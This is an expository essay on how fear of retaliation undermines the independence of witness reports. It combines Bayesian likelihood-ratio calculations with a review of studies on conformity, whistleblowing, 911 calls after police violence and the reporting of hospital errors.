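# Independence of witness reports under fear of retaliation

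## Why several independent reports count for more than one

When several people separately report the same event, their agreement is usually much stronger evidence than any one of their reports. Courts, employers, journalists and historians all rely on this. The inference holds only if each report depends on what happened and not on the other reports, and fear of retaliation can make this false. Retaliation is any harm that someone inflicts on a witness for reporting, from dismissal or a lawsuit to shunning or violence. A witness is anyone with first-hand knowledge who could report, such as a victim, bystander, employee or contractor. If an employer dismisses one witness and the others hear of it, they may all stay silent for the same reason, or all repeat whatever version is safe, and the number of matching reports would then be a misleading guide to what happened.

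### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a witness reports a wrong with probability 0.6 if it occurred and 0.05 if it did not. The first probability is below 1 because witnesses miss things, doubt themselves or don't bother to report. The second is above zero because people make mistakes and sometimes lie. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change a listener's opinion. A report is informative when its ratio is far from 1.

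Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, takes its simplest form in odds: the odds after the report equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Let the listener start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. These invented figures make up the base case:

| What the listener hears | Odds that the wrong occurred | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
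| One report | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| Two reports | 144 to 9 | 94% |
| Three reports | 1,728 to 9 | 99.5% |
| Silence from all five witnesses | about 0.013 to 9 | 0.15% |

The last row works the same way. A witness stays silent with probability 0.4 if the wrong occurred and 0.95 if it did not, so each silence has a ratio of about 0.42, and five of them multiply to about 0.013. One silence is fairly weak evidence that the wrong did not occur, but many together are very strong evidence. The 57% for one report therefore applies to a listener who has asked one witness and does not yet know how the rest would answer. If one of five witnesses reports and the other four, asked the same question, say nothing, the probability is 4%, which is lower than the listener's starting probability.

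### What "independent" has to mean

Multiplying the ratios is the step that needs justifying. Write A for the claim and E1 and E2 for the two reports. One rule of probability holds whatever the witnesses are like:

P(E1 and E2 | A) = P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | E1, A)

The same rule holds with "not A" in place of A. So the factor that the second report contributes is P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not A), its likelihood ratio *given that the first report is already in*. The listener may put the plain 12 there only if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, the first report makes no further difference to the second:

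P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)
P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

This is called conditional independence. Philosophers also say that the fact "screens off" the reports from one another. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, explains this usage.

Reports that meet this condition are still correlated, and they should be. In the base case, a given witness has a 10.5% chance of reporting before anyone has spoken and about a 36% chance once another witness has reported. The chance rises only because the first report is evidence that the wrong occurred, and a witness is more likely to report if it did.

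Ordinary statistical independence, where one report leaves the probability of the other unchanged, is a different property and the wrong one to require. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent in that sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. In an invented example, two guards watch opposite sides of a warehouse, and each reports a disturbance on half of all nights, with no correlation between them. A theft has occurred on 90% of the nights when exactly one guard reports, but on only 50% of the nights when both do, because the cause is then often a storm. No theft has occurred when neither reports. Thefts therefore occur on 57.5% of all nights. One guard's report raises the probability of theft to 70%, and the second guard's report lowers it to 50%. *The corroboration paradox* (2013) is named for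 failures of this sort, in which two pieces of evidence each favour a claim but do not strengthen one another.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that if the crime screens off the testimonies from one another, two supporting testimonies raise the probability of guilt higher than either could alone. They add that screening off is sufficient but not necessary. The product rule above explains why. A second report adds support if its factor exceeds 1, which means that, given the first report, the second is still more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The report of a witness influenced by another can still have a factor above 1, but the listener can no longer use the full 12.

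### How independence fails

Copying is the clearest way for reports to fail to be independent. If the second witness repeats whatever the first one said, the second report would have followed whether the claim was true or false, so its factor is 1 and the listener should stay at 57%. Partial copying also makes the second report much weaker. A second witness who copies the first half the time, and otherwise speaks from personal knowledge, brings the listener to 67%, compared with 94% for an independent witness.

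Witnesses can share a common source even if they don't copy one another. If five colleagues all heard the story from one woman in accounts, their reports together count for no more than one witness's report.

Collusion can turn a second report into evidence against the allegation. Suppose that when one witness makes a false report, a friend makes a matching one four times in five. The second report is then more likely if nothing happened (0.8) than if something did (0.6), so hearing it should lower the listener's confidence that something happened from 57% to 50%.

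Sources can share a bias without communicating, so they can make similar errors even when each works alone. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) describes several doctors who trained on the same poor course, and an intelligence agency with several reports of weapons of mass destruction, all from sources that used the same flawed approach. The paper treats this as a weaker dependence than direct communication because people from the same school differ in how well they use what they learned.

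Their list of dependences covers communication, shared sources and shared backgrounds, but not a shared incentive to stay silent, which fear of retaliation can create. For example, five employees might each see a manager falsify a record on a different day and never discuss it. Their observations are independent. But if the manager then dismisses one of them for complaining and the other four find out, those four share a reason to stay silent.

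Before a listener hears a report, a witness has to perceive the event and decide to speak. Given the truth about the event, the witnesses' perceptions can be independent of one another while their decisions to speak are not, because the same dismissal affects all four decisions. This common cause is called shared fear, a condition that lowers every witness's chance of reporting at once. A listener who multiplies in a factor of 0.42 for each of the four silences counts one dismissal four times. The usual check for contaminated testimony, asking whether the witnesses talked to each other, would not detect this dependence, because they didn't.

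### Witnesses of unknown reliability

The base case also assumes that the listener knows the 0.6 and the 0.05, which real listeners rarely do. Philosophers came to this problem through a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Lewis argued that each witness's report proves little alone but that their agreement proves a lot, because a false witness has so many stories to choose from that two are unlikely to tell the same one.

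A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 100 people are equally likely to be the culprit, each witness has a one-in-ten chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness names someone at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 1% to 11%. A second independent witness who names Smith raises it to 60%, and a third to 95%. With only two suspects, Smith starts at 50%, and three witnesses raise that only to 65%, because unreliable witnesses will often name the same person by chance. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a report that was less plausible to begin with can end up deserving more confidence if several independent witnesses give it.

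Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility for their agreement to support a claim. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if no witness had any alone. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given conditional independence. If each report leaves the probability of A unchanged, so do both together, because their likelihood ratios multiply and 1 × 1 = 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds an exception for testimonies that also agree on incidental details. Outside that exception, reports from people who would have said the same thing whatever happened do not change the probability of A, however many people give them.

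A listener can also revise their opinion of the witness. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives an answer unrelated to it. The listener assigns one probability to the claim and another to the witness's reliability, and revises both after each report.

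Take a claim that starts at 30% and witnesses with an even chance of being reliable, and let an unreliable witness affirm the claim nine times in ten regardless. After one affirmative report the claim rises to about 48%, while the witness's reliability *falls* to 25%, because a yes-sayer was more likely to produce that answer than an honest observer was. Two more independent witnesses who agree take the claim to 80% and bring the first witness's reliability back up to 42%. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this as agreement "giving back" credibility that one witness had lost. She also notes that a witness loses none when the claim was improbable merely because it was specific, like the number of a winning lottery ticket. (The witness who names Smith out of 100 suspects is in that position.)

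If the three witnesses are instead reliable or unreliable as a group, say because one trainer taught them all, their three reports raise the probability of the claim to only 50%, barely more than a single report does.

A listener judging a set of statements has to consider who the witnesses are and how they came to speak, as well as how well the statements fit together. Bovens and Hartmann, and later Olsson with a different proof, showed that no measure of fit can guarantee that the better-fitting set is the more probable one, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, which of two sets of three statements is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are assumed to be.

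Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to the model's treatment of unreliable sources as randomisers. The objection matters for frightened witnesses because they all lean towards the safest answer instead of answering at random.

### How well people notice dependence

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about the Japanese economy. Two groups each read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For one group, the optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for the other, they all cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, citing four experts raised confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points over the comparison group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Readers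 could pick out afterwards which experts the articles had cited, so they had not simply overlooked the names.

The researchers consider that people may have had a sensible reason for this, such as assuming that four journalists would not all go to a poor expert. They reran the study with student essays in place of news articles and got much the same result. In a further experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, but even they showed no statistically reliable difference between the two kinds of agreement. However, the gap was 6 points and each group had only about 40 people, so the test could easily have missed a modest discount for repetition.

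The experiment closest to witness testimony came out differently. When the articles concerned a bear on a school campus, four separate eyewitnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one eyewitness cited four times raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that citing the same eyewitness again doesn't add another witness. They do worse with expert opinion, where it is harder to say what a second expert would add.

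More exposure also helps people give extra weight to independent sources. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence equally whether they came from one repeated expert or several different ones. After that, confidence levelled off for the repeated expert but kept rising for the different experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern, but neither experiment tested another topic. The paper also cites work by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent agreement.

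People account for dependence even better when they are told about it directly. In two experiments with 100 participants each, Madsen and colleagues had three economists predict a stock market crash. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and recovered as the other two agreed, matching Bovens and Hartmann's model. Belief in the crash then dropped when participants learned that all three had studied at the same school, even if they did not know whether the school was good or bad. It did not drop when they learned that the economists had gone to different schools.

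In all these studies, the sources gave reports, and the experimenters stated the link between them in the written materials. Participants never had to judge what it meant that several people had said nothing, or work out for themselves that one event had kept them all quiet.

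## How seeing one witness punished changes what the others say

After the dismissal in the example of the falsified record, the four remaining employees still know what they knew before, but they have new reasons to keep quiet. If they complain, they may lose their jobs, achieve nothing, get no support, or be attacked by colleagues who want to look loyal. A frightened witness can have several of these reasons at once, but it is useful to separate them because a measure that removes one can leave the others in place. Generous unemployment pay, for instance, helps someone who fears losing a salary but not someone who thinks nobody reads complaints.

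### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

A simple decision rule shows how one case can silence several people. Suppose that a witness reports when

p × B > q × C

Here p is the witness's estimate of the chance that a report will lead to a correction, and B is how much the witness values that correction. The witness's estimate of the chance of retaliation is q, and C is how much the retaliation would harm the witness. In an invented example, B is 100 and C is 200. The witness knows of ten earlier complaints, of which three led to a correction and one to the complainant's dismissal, and so estimates p as 0.3 and q as 0.1. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the witness reports.

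An eleventh complaint ends with the complainant dismissed and nothing corrected. The estimate of q rises to 2 in 11 and the estimate of p falls to 3 in 11. The expected cost is now 36 and the expected gain 27, so the witness stays silent. A witness who knew of 100 earlier complaints, with the same proportions, would still speak up, because the cost would rise only to about 22 and the gain would stay near 30. On this rule, one punishment deters colleagues most where complaints are rare or secret, because they know of few other cases.

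An employee deciding whether to complain usually has little to go on except the one or two cases that everyone in the building talks about. Even researchers lacked large-sample evidence on what happens to whistleblowers, so Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 people who had sued firms under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. The study divides the consequences into career, financial and social ones, so C is more than lost wages.

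In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave a well-known account of how a whole workforce can come to believe that p is low and q is high. They argued that managers who dislike criticism, and who assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and leave few ways to send bad news upwards. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. This is a theory, not a measurement, but it explains why silence may come from the workplace rather than from individual timidity. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) describes the same two worries among US employees who might contact a regulator. They are unsure that it will investigate, and they fear their employer's response. Many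 also don't know that the regulator has a whistleblower programme.

People who believe that reporting is pointless sometimes report anyway, or at least say they would. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) describes a survey by Bobo and Thompson about burglary. Only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take their complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents, yet about nine in ten in both groups said they would call. Reporting a burglary takes little effort and carries little risk, so even a small chance of a result may be enough. An employee with equally low expectations might stay silent if reporting could get them fired.

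A witness who expects to be the only one to report has good reason to expect both disbelief and retaliation. One report is much less persuasive than two, and an employer can dismiss one person much more easily than five. Some witnesses will speak only after a certain number of others have, and a dismissal removes someone who would have counted towards that number.

The last reason is that colleagues may shun or criticise a complainant even if they privately agree with the complaint, because joining in shows which side they are on.

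### The knowledge survives

Albert Bandura's 1965 experiment is the classic demonstration that seeing someone punished can suppress behaviour without removing the knowledge of how to do it. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. In one version another adult then rewarded the attacker, in another the attacker was scolded and spanked, and in a third nothing followed. According to a Macmillan textbook, children who had watched the punishment were much less likely to imitate the attack. When the experimenter then offered snacks and stickers for every act they could reproduce, virtually all of the children reproduced them, regardless of which ending they had seen.

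Bandura's is the only laboratory study in this section in which the observers see somebody receive a real penalty. He also controlled which film each child saw, so there is good reason to think the punishment caused the difference. But the children were deciding whether to copy bad behaviour, and seeing the adult punished may have both frightened them and reminded them that hitting is wrong. A witness who sees an employer fire a complainant has no reason to conclude that complaining was wrong.

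The second half of Bandura's experiment gives some hope of recovering what silent witnesses know. But the stickers gave the children a reason to perform the acts, and the request showed them that the adult in charge would permit it. We therefore can't tell from the result whether the reward or the safety mattered, which anyone designing a programme for witnesses would need to know. The children were also recalling a film from a few minutes earlier, whereas a frightened employee may stay silent for years and forget the details.

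### Losing an ally

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, participants faced no punishment for giving the right answer, only the discomfort of disagreeing with a room full of strangers. They had to say which of three lines matched another line in length. On the critical trials, several confederates (people working for the experimenter) first gave the same wrong answer. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) report Asch's figures in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*: 32% of answers on the critical trials were wrong, and 74% of participants gave at least one wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made almost no errors.

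Asch also gave some participants an ally, a confederate who answered correctly. He reported in 1955 that these participants made only about a quarter as many errors. In other variations, the participant lost the ally partway through. Errors rose sharply when the ally joined the majority, but rose less when the ally left the room with the excuse of an appointment, as though the earlier support still had some effect.

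A dismissed complainant resembles the ally who leaves in Asch's experiments, and a complainant whose employer pressures them into retracting resembles the ally who defects. If the comparison holds, a forced retraction would silence the remaining witnesses more than a dismissal would. This is only a suggestion, because Asch's ally left for an appointment, which is not a punishment, and the participants had no reason to fear being punished themselves.

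Asch's basic effect has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated his experiment with 210 participants, each facing five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%, almost the same as his. Paying participants for correct answers lowered the rate to 25%, a reduction of about a quarter. On political statements, where no answer is simply correct, 38% of responses followed the group. FORRT's record of replications, *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists another success in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials. These figures all come from unanimous groups, and the evidence that one ally makes a large difference is older.

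### Colleagues who punish what they privately believe

Willer and colleagues went further than Asch, whose participants only had to answer, and tested whether people who give in to a group will also turn against someone who does not. They had 52 undergraduates taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine and grade them from A to F. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and cup C contained added vinegar. Before grading, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, who were actually simulated by computer. The four praised A and, on the whole, graded B lower than C. After the student's turn, a last simulated taster, unlike the other four, gave A and B the same grade.

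Of the 51 students left after a computer crash erased one student's data, 27 graded B below the identical wine A, 13 graded the two equally, and 11 preferred B. All the students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Willer and colleagues told a random half of them that these grades would be public and the other half that they would be anonymous. Students who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the other tasters when the grades were public, but preferred the dissenter when they were anonymous. Students who had not gone along preferred the dissenter either way.

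A second experiment with 76 students used a meaningless passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as a hoax, and attributed it to an invented Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, between a C and a D. Those who graded it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73, about a B minus. When the students who had praised the passage then rated the other participants publicly, they favoured those who had also praised it over the lone critic. In private, they rated them about equally.

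The difference between public and private judgments is good evidence that some of the criticism was for show. But the groups were small, with only about 13 students who had gone along in each condition of the wine experiment. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign who went along, so those students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In an earlier pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, and the students ignored them. Willer and colleagues tentatively concluded that mild pressure works only when people are somewhat unsure of their own judgment. If so, it will be easier to recruit coworkers against someone who complains about an ambiguous accounting practice than about an obvious forgery. But fear of losing a job is much stronger pressure than a stranger's opinion of one's taste in wine, and might work in clear cases too.

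No student had seen the dissenter suffer anything before deciding how to treat them, because the researchers told each student to submit the skill grades first. The experiments therefore show how punishment by peers can arise, but not how watching it affects other people. A witness who expects to be punished by peers has a reason to stay silent even if the employer does not retaliate.

A third experiment by Willer and colleagues found that people who used the tactic of criticising a dissenter looked more sincere in their own support for the group's view. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that audiences often notice the ulterior motive, and they ran experiments to identify when. An employee who loudly condemns a complainant may therefore not convince anyone that they are sincere.

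Whether such behaviour spreads seems to depend on how much people can see of one another. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) presents a computer model in which a few fanatics support a norm that nearly everyone else opposes. When every agent could observe every other, support for the norm never snowballed. When agents saw only their immediate neighbours, an unpopular norm could take hold locally and then spread. Surprisingly, adding more fanatics, or more links between distant agents, made this less likely. The model suggests that isolated teams are more vulnerable than a workforce that can talk freely across departments, but none of these studies tested that claim on employees.

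### Emergency calls after a publicised beating

Field studies involve real danger, but they make it much harder to establish cause. The best-known one concerns Frank Jude, a Black man whom off-duty police officers beat severely in Milwaukee in October 2004 after accusing him of stealing a police badge. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005, with a photograph of his injuries.

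Desmond and colleagues examined calls to 911, the US emergency number, in 596 Milwaukee neighbourhoods of about 1,000 people each, from March 2004 to the end of 2005. They estimated the trend in crime-related calls before the story and extended it forward, adjusting for season, differences between neighbourhoods and the amount of recorded crime. They then estimated how many calls people did not make by comparing this projection with their fitted curve for the period after the story. The difference was about 22,200 calls over the year, in a period when people made about 110,000. This was a shortfall of roughly 17%, and 56% of it was in predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

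Two checks favoured their interpretation. Calls about traffic accidents rose over the same weeks, so people had not simply stopped using 911. Crime calls from Black neighbourhoods did not change in the weeks right after the beating, when only people close to Jude would have known about it. If the later fall was real, it required publicity, which fits observers reacting to a punishment they had heard about.

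Milwaukee residents learned from the Jude case that the officers who answer their reports could be dangerous. The case therefore tests fear or distrust of the people who receive a report. It tests fear of retaliation for making one only indirectly, because Jude was not a witness and the officers were not punishing him for a report.

Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the estimate depended on one unusual week, the last in the series, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls about crime in general or about violent crime. Analyses focused on the weeks around publication also found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the whole city, and the raw call counts were stable.

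Desmond and colleagues themselves found no sudden change at publication. Their estimate of missing calls came from a gradually widening gap between the fitted curve and a projection covering most of a year. A small error in the projection's slope adds up to thousands of calls over that period, and a single odd value at the end of a series can substantially change a fitted curve. The estimate of 22,200 missing calls is therefore fragile, even if the explanation is plausible.

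In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) accepted that the outlying week needed scrutiny. In response to the point about stable raw counts, they stressed that temperature and season affect crime. The story appeared in February, and calls in Milwaukee normally fall in winter and peak in summer, so steady numbers in the spring could hide a drop if calls would otherwise have risen. This is a fair objection to reading the raw counts on their own, but the original estimate still depends on one week.

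Results for other cases are mixed. In the 2016 study, calls in Milwaukee fell after the local press reported that an officer had struck Danyall Simpson, a Black teenager, in the face with a flashlight. They fell by less after New York police killed Sean Bell, and rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in California. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) covered 25 publicised cases of police brutality in 22 US cities and found little evidence that they reduced 911 calls. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, but it covers far more cases than the 2016 study, and together with Zoorob's reanalysis it makes a large, general fall in calls doubtful.

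### Counting the events as well as the reports

A stable number of calls does not prove that people are still willing to call. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so a rise in crime can hide a fall in reporting. Desmond and colleagues suspected something similar in Milwaukee, where they counted 87 homicides in the six months from March 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. Zoorob disputes that the story had anything to do with the murders. Either way, the same problem affects any workplace that counts complaints without separately measuring wrongdoing.

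*Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025) measures gunfire directly, using the networks of microphones that many US cities have to detect and locate shots whether or not anyone calls the police. It then divides the number of 911 calls by the number of gunshots detected. If a city had 1,000 calls and 100 shots in one week, then 900 calls and 150 shots in another, calls would have fallen by only 10%, but calls per shot would have fallen by 40%, from 10 to 6.

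Ang and colleagues found that after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, gunshots rose sharply in 13 major cities while calls to the police declined. They found this pattern in both white and non-white neighbourhoods, and it lasted longer than the protests. They also used a national survey, which showed that crime victims had become less likely to report. In a 2023 draft, they attributed the survey result to fear of police harassment, while the published abstract refers to mistrust. These are different reasons for silence, because someone who mistrusts the police may think that calling is useless without thinking that it is dangerous.

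The ratio of 911 calls to gunshots is stronger evidence than a count of calls, but it can fall for other reasons. *City Journal*, an opinion magazine, objected that the same data could reflect a decline in police activity and not in public trust. Ang and colleagues had tested one version of this explanation and found no large decline in how quickly the police responded. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) compared city blocks exposed to a police shooting with other blocks and found no decrease in traffic stops, patrols or arrests on the exposed blocks, although their setting was different. A more basic problem is that people call 911 about many things besides gunfire, so if shootings rise faster than burglaries and fights, calls per shot will fall even if everyone remains just as willing to call. The murder also took place during a pandemic that had already disrupted daily life. The survey of victims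 avoids the problem with the ratio because it records whether people who experienced a crime reported it.

### When losing a job costs less

The best field evidence on employees shows what happens when retaliation becomes less harmful. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) uses large increases in US unemployment benefits. Losing a job is one of the most severe forms of retaliation, and these increases reduce its cost for every employee in a workplace at once. In the decision rule above, C falls while the facts that people could report stay roughly the same.

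Heese and Perez-Cavazos found that higher unemployment benefits led employees to file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The increase was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This supports the explanation that higher benefits made employees less afraid of retaliation. If complaints had risen for an unrelated reason, such as a campaign to publicise workers' rights, there would be less reason to expect the increase mainly in those firms.

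The increases also led to more recorded violations and more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had substance. But a regulator that receives more complaints will probably inspect more workplaces, and inspectors may find something wrong in many of them. Finding more violations therefore does not establish that the new complaints were as reliable as the earlier ones. That would require comparing the share of complaints that inspectors confirmed before and after the change.

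The study measures the effect of a general threat becoming easier to bear, not the effect of a particular colleague losing a job. But it does establish that some employees knew about hazards, said nothing, and would have spoken if the consequences had been milder, which the police studies leave uncertain. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* reports the opposite change among immigrant workers, linking tougher immigration enforcement with fewer complaints and less safe workplaces, so a regulator who looked only at complaints would have thought conditions were improving.

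### Hospital units with more recorded errors

When Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in the 1990s, she expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported the reverse in the eight units studied. Detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends on both the number of errors and how willing staff are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

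The nurses' own words support Edmondson's suspicion. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes managers who ranged from authoritarian and punitive to open and supportive. A nurse under a punitive manager said of a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, nurses in the two units with the most recorded errors called mistakes natural and normal to document, and said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. The researcher who gathered these descriptions did not know the error rates or what Edmondson suspected, so he could not have shaped his observations to fit them.

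Edmondson studied only eight units and could not randomly assign managers to them. Nobody had a complete count of the errors that occurred, so some of the well-led units may actually have made more, perhaps because they had sicker patients. The study is persuasive mainly because the result was the opposite of what she had predicted, and because a second observer independently found the difference in fear that would explain it.

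The effect can also be local. Edmondson attributed the differences to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, not to the hospital as a whole. People in a group of that size will all know how the manager treated the last person who admitted a mistake. Someone comparing units within one hospital could easily conclude that the unit with the most frightened staff was the safest.

### How large the effect is

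None of these studies followed a group of witnesses to the same wrong, observed one of them suffer for reporting it, and measured how many of the others then spoke, so there is no good estimate of the effect that matters most here. A researcher could not ethically arrange a real dismissal, and employers don't dismiss people at random. An employer who retaliates openly probably frightened people beforehand too, so a simple comparison with other firms would mix the effect of the dismissal with the effect of the employer.

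The evidence for a general causal link is strong. Randomised experiments show that observed punishment suppresses behaviour and that an audience changes what people will say, while the unemployment benefit study shows that real employees report more when retaliation would hurt them less. The size of the effect is much less certain. The only figure that resembles a reduction in reporting after a publicised punishment is the 17% from Milwaukee, which depends on one week of data. Even if accurate, it would lower a witness's chance of reporting a real wrong only from the base case of 0.6 to about 0.5.

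That is probably a poor guide to a workplace because it is an average over a whole city, including many people who had never heard of Frank Jude or did not think his treatment had anything to do with them. The four colleagues of a dismissed employee all know the person, work for the same manager and depend on the same employer for their pay. The effect on them could be several times larger, and Edmondson's results are consistent with that, but no study here measures it. A listener who hears nothing from those four should therefore consider a range of values for how much the dismissal reduced their willingness to speak, including a nearly total reduction.

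## Calculating with silence and reports when fear is shared

The four colleagues of a dismissed employee may be silent because nothing happened or because they are afraid, and a listener usually can't tell which. The listener can still calculate the probabilities by treating fear as a second unknown, alongside whether the wrongdoing happened.

### Adding fear to the base case

Suppose that either all the witnesses are afraid or none are, and that fear has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the wrong occurred. Unafraid witnesses behave as in the base case. Fear cuts the chance of a report tenfold, from 0.6 to 0.06 if the wrong occurred and from 0.05 to 0.005 if it did not. Once the truth and the presence of fear are both fixed, each witness decides independently, so the listener can multiply within each state and then average the two states:

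P(k reports and n − k silences | A) = f × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k) + (1 − f) × u^k × (1 − u)^(n − k)

Here A is the claim that the wrong occurred, f is the probability of fear if A is true, and a and u are the chances that an afraid and an unafraid witness will report it. The same formula with the figures for "not A" gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. For five silences:

- If the wrong occurred: 0.5 × 0.94^5 + 0.5 × 0.4^5 = 0.367 + 0.005 = 0.372
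- If it did not: 0.5 × 0.995^5 + 0.5 × 0.95^5 = 0.488 + 0.387 = 0.875

The ratio is 0.372 / 0.875 = 0.425, almost the same as the 0.421 for a single silence from a witness known to be unafraid. The probability of the wrong falls from 10% to 4.5%, whereas a listener who ignored fear would have put it at 0.15%. Almost all of the 0.372 comes from the first term, because five frightened witnesses to a real wrong would all keep quiet about three times in four, compared with about one time in a hundred for five unafraid witnesses.

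The calculation depends on the fear being shared. If each witness had a separate 50% chance of being afraid, the listener would average over fear for each witness and then multiply across witnesses, and five silences would have a ratio of about 0.16. Separate fears would have to coincide to silence everyone, whereas a single dismissal can frighten all the witnesses into silence.

The size of the effect also matters, because a listener could ignore fear that slightly reduces reporting but not fear that removes most reports. If fear cut reporting by only 17%, the disputed figure from Milwaukee, the ratio for five silences would still be 0.027, and the probability would fall to 0.3%.

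### One report and four silences

In the base case, one report and four silences lowered the probability of the wrong from 10% to 4%. With possible fear, the sums are:

- If the wrong occurred: 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.94^4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 = 0.0311
- If it did not: 0.5 × 0.005 × 0.995^4 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 = 0.0228

The ratio is now 1.36, and the probability rises to 13%, so the same five answers that counted against the complainant now slightly support the complainant.

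The result is an average of two different conclusions. A listener certain that the witnesses were unafraid would still put the probability that the complaint is true at 4%, while one certain that they were afraid would raise it to 52%, since frightened colleagues would probably have said nothing even if the complaint were true. The average is closer to 4% because frightened witnesses seldom report anything, so the one report lowers the probability that they were afraid from 50% to 19%. An investigator who could establish whether the four were afraid would therefore learn a lot about whether the complaint is true, even if they said nothing more about the event.

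When fear cuts true and false reports in the same proportion, reports considered alone are as convincing as before. One report still has a ratio of 0.06 / 0.005 = 12, and two reports still have a ratio of 144. Fear of this kind makes reports rarer, but it weakens only the evidence from silence.

### When more silence means less

A harsher assumption is that frightened witnesses never report. The ratio for n silences then simplifies to:

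(1 + 0.4^n) / (1 + 0.95^n)

It falls to its lowest value, 0.565, at four silences and then rises back towards 1. A listener who hears nothing from fifty people should therefore be less reassured than one who hears nothing from four.

| Silent witnesses | No fear | Fear cuts reporting tenfold | Fear silences everyone | Fear silences everyone and is likelier if the wrong occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
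| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.45 | 0.565 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.570 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 3.06 |

The first four silences nearly rule out the possibility that the wrong occurred and the witnesses felt free to report it. Further silences count against the possibility that nothing happened and nobody was afraid, because unafraid people occasionally report things that did not happen. With fifty such people, the chance of no mistaken or malicious complaints is only 8%. Fear becomes the best explanation for so much silence, and frightened people would stay silent whether or not the wrong occurred.

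The climb depends on that 5% rate of false reports. If nobody made false reports, the ratio would fall to 0.5 and stay there. A real workplace where hundreds of people make no complaints of any kind is suspicious for the same reason, since some complaints are always unfounded.

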